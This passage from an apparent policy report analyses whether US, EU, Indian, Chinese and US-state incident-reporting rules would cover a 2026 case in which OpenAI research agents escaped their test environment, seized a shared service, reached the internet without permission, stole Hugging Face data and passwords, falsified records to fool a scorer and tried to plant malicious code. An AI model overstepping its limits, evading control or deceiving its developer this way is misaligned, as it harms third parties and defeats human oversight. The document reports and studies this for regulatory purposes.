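Hugging Face would probably be a covered entity. The proposal's information technology criteria cover any company that maintains software with direct access to networks or computing resources, or software designed to control access to data. Hugging Face maintains widely used programs for downloading and running AI models, and its platform controls who can see private files. It might also qualify by size, but that depends on its revenue, which it does not publish. The intrusion would probably count as substantial, because the agents took internal data and passwords.

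The deadline would have changed little. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, so by then at the latest it had a reasonable belief that it had been attacked. Its report would have been due by 16 July, the day it disclosed the attack to the public. It could have described the attack in detail and said that an AI agent had carried it out, but it could not have said whose agent it was.

Even so, a report might have sped up attribution. If Hugging Face had already found the name of the OpenAI server when it reported, CISA could have called OpenAI days before the two companies worked out the connection themselves. But someone at CISA would have had to notice the name among the technical details and act on it.

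The main limit of CIRCIA for AI incidents is that the duty to report falls on the attacked organisation. OpenAI would not have had to report what its agents did to Hugging Face, even after it made the connection on 20 July. The owners of the other services its agents had entered could hardly have formed a reasonable belief about an intrusion they hadn't noticed. Their 72 hours might therefore have started only when OpenAI told them, about two weeks after the attack.

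OpenAI could still have had a duty to report as a victim of its own agents. It sells services to the federal government, which would make it a covered entity under the proposal. If the compromise its staff discovered on 5 July was a substantial incident, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that the damage was too slight to count, or that agents in its own test were not intruders. The report would also have described a security fault that OpenAI thought it was fixing, so CISA would have had little reason to warn anyone.

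Many victims will know less than Hugging Face did. An agent that logs in with a stolen password can look much like a person doing the same, and CISA may not prompt victims to consider which it was. On 9 November 2026, CISA introduced a more detailed form for reporting incidents. As Mascellino describes it, the form covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider. It classifies the attacker's actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods. None of the questions he describes concerns AI, so a victim could report everything an agent did without recording that the attacker was an agent.

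CISA has not said whether it will use this form under CIRCIA. The proposal lets it change the form's questions without writing a new rule, so it could easily add one about AI. The question would have to allow for uncertainty, perhaps by having victims record what made them suspect an AI agent, such as the speed of the actions or text left in the logs.

### Industry's case for fewer reports

CISA held town hall meetings on the proposal in June 2026, after a shutdown of its parent department delayed them. According to Fein and colleagues, many participants wanted CISA to drop the size criterion, which covers large companies in a critical sector regardless of what they do there. Several said the definition of a substantial incident, which can include incidents affecting systems unrelated to critical infrastructure, would swamp CISA with reports of little value. Commenters had raised similar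 complaints about the written proposal, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (Wiley Rein, 2026).

CISA did not promise to narrow the rule, and repeatedly asked critics for specific wording and objective criteria. When participants said that 72 hours was too short for such a detailed report, CISA replied that victims could send what they knew and add the rest later. Some also worried that CISA would collect descriptions of many companies' defences and unfixed weaknesses in one place. CISA acknowledged the risk and invited suggestions for what to cut from the reports. Fein and colleagues think CISA may accept shorter reports so that they still arrive quickly. That would make sense for incidents involving AI agents, because the victim often cannot answer the harder questions within three days.

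The other complaint is about duplicate reporting. A federal review in 2023 examined 52 existing or proposed requirements to report cyber incidents, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one attack on a utility can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions. Poireault reports that CIRCIA would cover 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that already report to the Department of Defense. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* that another 72-hour rule, for federal contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information, is nearly finished.

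CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it must already send similar information to another federal agency in a similar time, and that agency has an agreement to share reports with CISA. But the proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. In September the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). At the town halls, CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not promise to loosen the test for similarity.

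The case against duplicate reports is stronger than the case for a narrower scope. If one agency forwards a report promptly, CISA doesn't need a second copy from the victim. With a narrower scope, CISA would never receive some reports, and the victims of an AI agent, such as a platform for sharing models, may not look like critical infrastructure. The industry is right, though, that too many minor reports could delay the urgent ones.

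### Faster rules in Europe, India and China

Several other jurisdictions require a first notice much sooner than CIRCIA does. Most of them require less information in that notice, so their deadlines are easier to meet than they appear.

The 24-hour early warning under the EU's NIS2 directive must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact, and any available technical traces of the attacker. NIS2 also covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption, even if they have not yet done so. If an agent gained control of an important system but had not used that control, the incident could therefore be reportable earlier in the EU than in the United States.

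Banks and other financial firms in the EU follow a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Detailed rules published in February 2025 require a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of it. If the firm classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from that decision. The notice describes the incident, how the firm discovered it, which criteria made it major and which EU countries it affects. AI agents can attack at any hour, and one attacked Hugging Face on a Saturday. If the deadline falls on a weekend or holiday, some firms can wait until noon on the next working day, but banks and trading venues cannot.

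India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, issued directions in 2022 that require organisations to report listed types of incident within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. The directions apply to companies of any size. Under CERT-In's guidance, organisations can send the information they have within six hours and the rest later. The list includes attacks on AI systems, but not attacks by them. Read literally, the directions require any organisation that notices an incident to report it, not only the victim. If a developer with a presence in India saw its agent break into another company, it might therefore have to report the break-in, which CIRCIA would not require.

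China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025 and have the shortest deadlines. Operators must report all but the lowest of four grades of incident. Operators of critical infrastructure have at most one hour to report to their sector's authority and the police. Most other operators have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator. In practice the time runs from discovery, because an operator can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The first notice must identify the organisation and system affected and give the time, type, severity and impact of the incident and the measures taken. If the operator cannot yet determine the cause, it can send that later, along with any leads on the attacker. For the two most serious grades, the sector's authority must then inform the national regulators within half an hour.

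| Rule | What starts the deadline | First notice due | What the first notice must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (proposed rule) | Reasonable belief that a covered incident occurred | 72 hours | A detailed form, with "unknown" allowed |
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Whether the cause may be malicious; possible effects abroad |
| DORA | Classification as major, or awareness | 4 hours from classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness | Description, discovery, criteria met, countries affected |
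| India | Noticing the incident or being told of it | 6 hours | What the organisation knows so far |
| China, critical infrastructure | In practice, discovery | 1 hour | Organisation, system, time, type, severity, impact, measures taken |
| China, most other operators | In practice, discovery | 4 hours | The same |

None of these first notices has to establish whether an AI agent was responsible, which is reasonable for a quick warning. The Chinese deadlines are the most likely to distract operators from containing an incident, because an operator with one hour has to grade the incident at the same time. NIS2's early warning avoids most of that work and still reaches the authority two days sooner than a CIRCIA report would.

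## Serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the provider of the AI to report, whereas CIRCIA requires the organisation under attack to do so. The provider often has evidence that the victim lacks. When Wei and Heim checked in July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

The Act imposes two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists as dangerous, such as screening job applicants or controlling a water supply, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. A company that sells a recruitment agent built on its own frontier model could have to report under both articles.

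### High-risk systems: Article 73

Both duties concern a "serious incident". As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, Article 3(49) covers any incident or malfunction in which an AI system causes one of four harms, directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
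- serious harm to property or the environment

Breaking into a computer counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms, so an attempt that the provider stops in time does not count.

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident occurred. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, it must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The article also sets outer limits, which run from awareness of the incident:

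- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

Read literally, the Act requires a provider to report within 15 days even if it still doesn't know the cause. This reading fits the text better than that of the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), which says the deadlines start only once the provider knows about the incident and has found at least a likely link to its system. Under Taylor Wessing's reading, a slow investigation would postpone the deadline, which matters for AI agents because linking an incident to a particular system can take a long time.

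The Act is less clear about whose awareness counts. The limits run from when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital notices a fault on Monday and tells the software company on Thursday, the company may already have used three of its days, in which case a two-day limit would have passed.

The two-day limit is also hard to apply because engineers may need longer than that to find out whether damage to a power grid or water system is irreversible. A blackout that they reverse the same afternoon arguably doesn't fall under the limit, however many people it affects. A cautious provider would report before deciding whether the damage is irreversible. The article allows an incomplete initial report if that is necessary to meet the deadline.

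After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence without delaying repairs for long, since the provider only has to give notice. But the rule covers only the AI system itself, and much of the evidence about an agent is in the surrounding services. Within two days of finding the compromise, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service that its agents had taken over, and even under Article 73 it might not have had to tell anyone first.

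The authority then has seven days from the notification to take "appropriate measures", which under EU product law can include ordering a recall. Few reporting laws set a deadline for this stage. Combined with the reporting deadlines, this means the authority must respond within nine days of awareness for critical infrastructure, 17 days for a death and 22 days for other harms. National authorities must also notify the European Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not they have acted on it.

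### The Commission's draft guidance

Article 73 required the Commission to publish guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission issued a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the draft's stated purposes for reporting include early warning for authorities, accountability for providers and timely corrective measures.

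Under the draft, an AI system causes harm "indirectly" when someone acts on its output and harm follows. For example, a system might misread a scan and lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. This broad test suits AI agents, whose actions often do harm through other people's systems. If an agent deleted a clinic's appointment records and a patient came to serious harm after missing treatment, the agent's provider would probably have to report it.

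The draft is narrower on property and the environment. According to Taylor Wessing, whether property damage is serious depends partly on how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. For the environment, the draft refers to existing EU directives, which focus on irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. Stolen passwords that the victim replaces within a week would be hard to fit into either category.

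Much of the draft concerns overlap with other laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of systems for the listed high-risk uses to report only infringements of fundamental rights if they already have an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. The same applies to AI in medical devices.

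The exemption avoids duplicate reports, but it can keep information from AI regulators. A bank that provides its own high-risk system might report a failure to its financial supervisor under DORA and send nothing to the AI authority. Article 73 does not require the supervisor to pass the report on. The Commission asked for examples of such overlaps in its consultation, so it knows the boundaries are unclear.

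The Commission's guidance does not appear to have a final version yet. Latham & Watkins expected one to apply from 2 August 2026. A Commission document of November 2025, published by the Council of the EU, listed the guidance as under preparation, and in May 2026 the Commission's website still had only the draft. Providers can use the draft to prepare, but the Commission could still change it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

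Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, the EU brought into force the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that postpones the rules on high-risk systems. It may also postpone Article 73, depending on the law's wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is in Chapter IX of the Act, which the Omnibus does not postpone, and the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the Omnibus left alone began to apply on that date. The Omnibus does postpone Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

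In practice, Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to. Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, determines which systems are high-risk, and until it applies, no system has that status in law. A lawyer could argue that Article 6 merely describes a category and that Article 73 can already refer to it.

That reply conflicts with Article 111(2). Under the amended article, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly from that date. All high-risk systems on sale today predate December 2027, so nearly all of them are exempt from the reporting duty for now. The exceptions are narrow, such as certain large IT systems that the EU runs.

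The exemption can also last well beyond 2027. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. A company that launches a recruitment system in November 2027 could sell it for years without having to report serious incidents, provided it never changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. AI products tend to change often, so the exemption may matter less than it would for products that rarely change, such as lifts, but it gives providers a reason to describe each update as minor.

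The Omnibus also makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says this strengthens central enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems in this group will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The reporting deadlines will be the same, and the AI Office will also have seven days to act. If another company builds a high-risk system on OpenAI's model, it will still report to a national authority. Reports of similar harm caused by two agents running on the same model could therefore go to different regulators.

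### General-purpose models: Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The article covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

Providers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the only time limit in the article, "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, specifies the number of days.

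| Kind of harm | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate category |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

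Under the Code, the reporting period starts when a provider becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, whereas Article 73 starts it at awareness of the incident itself. The Code's rule is reasonable for companies whose models have millions of users, since they can't investigate every accident in the news. But the time a provider spends finding out whether its model was involved doesn't count toward the deadline. A provider must report once it has a strong suspicion and can't wait for proof.

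The first report covers the basic facts, such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the provider's response. A full analysis of the cause can follow later. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code sets no deadline for resolving the incident. Signatories must keep their records for at least five years, compared with the two years proposed for victims under CIRCIA.

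Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code, unlike the Act, also uses the idea of a near miss. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to reassess their safety measures because of them, but they don't have to report them individually. A company could therefore record that an agent had almost escaped its test environment, tighten its security and tell the AI Office nothing until its next general update.

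By August 2025, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting rules. Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list.

Companies that have not signed the Code must still obey Article 55, but they must show the Commission by other means that they comply. No document sets the number of days they have to report "without undue delay". The AI Office could treat the Code's limits as a guide to what is reasonable, and a non-signatory could argue for longer.

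The Code is not law, even for signatories. The preamble to the Omnibus says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. A signatory that reports on the seventh day instead of the fifth has broken a commitment, but the Commission would still have to show that the delay was undue. The penalty can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the Commission gained its power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers of Hugging Face.

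Article 55 sets no time limit for the AI Office to respond to a report about a model. The seven-day rule applies only to high-risk systems.

### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was serious enough

Article 73 would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion even without the postponement. OpenAI had set its agents to break into practice targets, which is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

Article 55 is the more promising route, but the Act's definition of a serious incident fits the case poorly. Nobody died, and no failure of critical infrastructure has been reported. Hugging Face lost internal data and had to replace passwords, which may not amount to serious harm to property. If the agents took personal data about people in the EU, that might have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

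The Code fits much better, because the attack was plainly a cyberattack and the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches does not mention further harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it would have found it awkward to argue otherwise. Meta, which has not signed, could more easily claim that an intrusion with no lasting damage falls outside the Act.

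If the Code's five-day limit applied, it started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and the report was due by 25 July. The deadline was two weeks after the intrusion began and four days after OpenAI told the public, so the Code would not have required OpenAI to inform the AI Office before the public knew.

OpenAI might have had to file an earlier report about the compromise its staff found on 5 July. If they knew by then that agents were responsible, and the breach was serious enough, the deadline would have been 10 July, the day before agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that the damage was confined to its own systems, and the Code does not say how serious a breach has to be.

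### Whether the Act covers an unreleased model

Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reads this exclusion together with the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market", and argues that the duty to report serious incidents begins only once a model is on the market. It calls this a structural flaw in a law written for finished products.

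The Act also does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the Act as amended, retains this rule. OpenAI would struggle to rely on the exclusion because it is a commercial developer and tests models partly to decide how to build and protect its products.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The Act's preamble partly supports this warning. It treats a provider's own model as being on the market once the provider builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. It makes an exception for models used only in internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's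 rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products could fall outside this exception. A model that only takes hacking tests might qualify, but could lose the exception if it attacked someone.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat what a provider develops from one large training run as a single model throughout its life. If OpenAI made the research model from the same run as a model it sells, the two could count as one, and the incident would then involve a model already on the market. Outsiders can't check whether the two share a training run, because OpenAI has withheld some background on the research model's training.

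The other agents ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Assuming it was already on the EU market in July, the exclusion for unreleased models would not apply, and Article 55 does not limit the reporting duty to incidents that customers cause. OpenAI might argue that a version with some safeguards switched off was a test version, not the product. We think the AI Office would have the stronger argument, since the underlying model is the same.

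It would be odd, though, if a duty to report this attack depended on the few agents that ran on a commercial model. A provider could avoid any such duty next time by testing only unreleased models, which are often the most capable and the least understood. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would object that they expect models to misbehave in tests and that reporting every failure would overwhelm the regulator. Limiting the rule to cases where the model reaches systems outside the test environment would meet most of that objection.

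### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September 2026). The report does not establish that OpenAI was required to file one, since a company can report out of caution, and both the Code and the Commission's reporting template state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Euractiv does not give the date of the report, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the five-day limit.

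Euractiv names two other incidents that OpenAI did not formally report. In one, its agents used the disused German wiki as a message board. Hennis understood that the Commission had confirmed a report about the wiki, but Euractiv's later account contradicts this and seems more reliable because the outlet had been in direct contact with the Commission. In the other, according to independent researchers, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

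Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. That seems likely, but the interpretation is defensible because neither incident clearly led to any of the four harms in the definition. Hennis thinks the wiki case probably fell below the threshold, but notes that the Code suggests watching public forums as one way to monitor released models. Such monitoring could have found the wiki posts, but OpenAI might still have had no duty to report them.

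The Commission's AI Office has also sent requests for information to providers of advanced models, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in late August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, reports that the requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, and that the AI Office sent them after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the questioning among the main developments.

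Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases at all. The Commission would be unlikely to request information about models it thought were clearly outside the law, though such a request is not a finding that the Act applies. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by stating in guidelines when an internal model counts as on the market and whether an intrusion with no lasting damage can be a serious incident. If it concludes that the current text excludes internal models or such intrusions, covering them would require an amendment.

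## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models whether or not the developer has released them, so it avoids the doubt over whether the EU AI Act covers OpenAI's unreleased research model. But it defines a reportable incident more narrowly than the EU's Code of Practice, and New York and Illinois have copied SB 53's definition. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

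### Who must report

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires every "frontier developer" to report incidents, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. The EU presumes systemic risk starting at a tenth of that amount. A company that only builds an agent on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. If its agent causes a reportable incident, the model's developer must report it after discovering it.

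A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, and only they can be fined for failing to report an incident.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. Others may have crossed the threshold since. The law does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders often cannot tell who is covered. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions, taking into account how easily outsiders could verify who meets them.

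### What counts as a critical safety incident

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
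4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require actual harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell the state. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report the theft of a model. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider version of the first category that includes property damage, but that version does not govern reporting.

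A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also do one of three things in the incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
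- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

An autonomous cyberattack that caused $900 million of damage and injured nobody would therefore fall below the damage and injury thresholds. A far more destructive attack might not qualify either if people were supervising the agent, because the cyberattack clause covers only attacks without human supervision. In the 2025 spying campaign that Anthropic uncovered, for instance, people approved the main steps. A developer may have to find out whether a person directed an attack before it can classify the incident, although attribution often comes much later.

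### The deadlines and the contents of a report

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, within 15 days of "discovering" it. The law does not specify whether discovery means learning of the event or learning that the event qualifies. Under the second reading, the time a developer spends investigating whether the event qualifies would not count towards the 15 days.

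If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule provides limited early warning because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. In the first three categories, someone must already have suffered harm and more harm must be imminent. LawAI notes that only the deception category allows a warning before anyone is hurt. The law does not require the police to pass the warning to the Office of Emergency Services, which might not hear of the incident until the ordinary report arrives.

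The report need only give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The developer does not have to give the cause, identify victims, describe what it has done to contain the incident, or state when it first noticed something wrong. The office therefore could not calculate how long the developer took to detect the incident, whereas CISA could under the proposed CIRCIA rule. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but is not required to.

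Members of the public can use the same reporting system. Hugging Face could have submitted a report on 16 July, although it would have had to explain why the attack qualified without knowing which model was involved. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the state's Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The law does not require either of them to warn other companies, and it sets no deadline for acting on a report. The first annual summary, with anonymised and combined information, is due to the legislature and the governor from 1 January 2027. If developers report only a few incidents a year, the office may be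 able to publish little without revealing which company was involved.

A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the law. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. In September 2026, for example, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a different part of SB 53 by releasing models without publishing promised risk assessments (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can notice when a public document is missing, but incident reports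 are confidential, so the state depends mostly on employees to reveal a failure to report. The law protects employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has failed to report.

### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The terms below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures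 Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Starting event | Discovery of the incident | Determination that an incident occurred, or learning facts that establish a reasonable belief | Learning facts that establish a reasonable belief |
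| Reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Maximum fine (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

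Illinois has the clearest starting event of the three laws. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whether or not anyone at the company has drawn that conclusion. A developer whose staff have the facts but misread them, as OpenAI's on-call staff misread the alert of 27 June, could miss the deadline without realising that it had started. New York uses the same test, but the clock can also start when the developer itself determines that an incident has occurred. If a company argued that it could wait until it had made that determination, a court would probably reject the argument because it would make the reasonable-belief test pointless.

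New York's law applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Any widely sold model meets that condition, but a research model that a company trains and tests only on computers outside the state might not, even if its agents attack a company in New York. The reporting section of the Illinois law has no such limit.

New York and Illinois require little more in an incident report than California does. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, but the audits cover the law's rules on safety frameworks and published reports, not its rules on incident reporting. An auditor might still discover an unreported incident, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

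All three states define a critical safety incident the same way. Under the shorter deadlines, authorities will receive the same reports sooner, but they won't receive reports of anything that California's law leaves out.

### Testing the Hugging Face attack against the definition

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena argued that the company might not have had to report the attack under the definition the three states share. The first three categories clearly didn't apply, since nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. That left the fourth category, which applies only if all its elements are present. They thought the attack might meet one or more of these elements but doubted it met all of them. Investigators have since published much more about what the agents did, and some of it strengthens the case for reporting.

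**Deception against the developer.** In July, no public account showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might just have used every available means to complete the task. The METR and Redwood investigators later found that some agents had falsified their own records, which is deception in the ordinary sense.

It is less clear that the agents did so to subvert OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". They seem to have been trying to fool the automated scorer, which measures how well a model performs, and it is debatable whether a scorer is also a control. The agents certainly subverted other controls when they took over a shared service and reached the internet without permission, but they did this mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is not the same as deceiving OpenAI. Logging in with someone else's password is closer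 to deception, but in the attack on Hugging Face it was Hugging Face that was deceived, and the law requires deception against the developer. This element is easier to establish than it was in July, but OpenAI would still have a reasonable defence.

SB 53 excludes deceptive behaviour only if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking of a practice target. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the behaviour arguably fell outside the exclusion, and the later evidence supports them. No instruction mentioned attacking another company, and the agents' first message board began with an agent in training, not in an evaluation.

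Of the three elements, this is the easiest to establish. OpenAI could reply that a test with many impossible tasks invites cheating, but a test can provoke cheating without being designed to.

Arnold and Llerena considered "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest element to satisfy. They accepted that autonomous hacking can make an agent's actions more consequential, but noted that most capability improvements do the same. An intrusion that caused little financial damage and no injuries seemed to them far short of the mass harm in the definition of catastrophic risk.

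The attack resembles two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control. The later findings also make serious damage easier to imagine, especially the finding that one agent tried to insert malicious changes into Hugging Face's code. Many companies run software from Hugging Face, so such changes could spread widely if nobody noticed them. Whether the damage could plausibly exceed $1 billion depends on which code the agent was trying to change and how quickly someone would have caught it.

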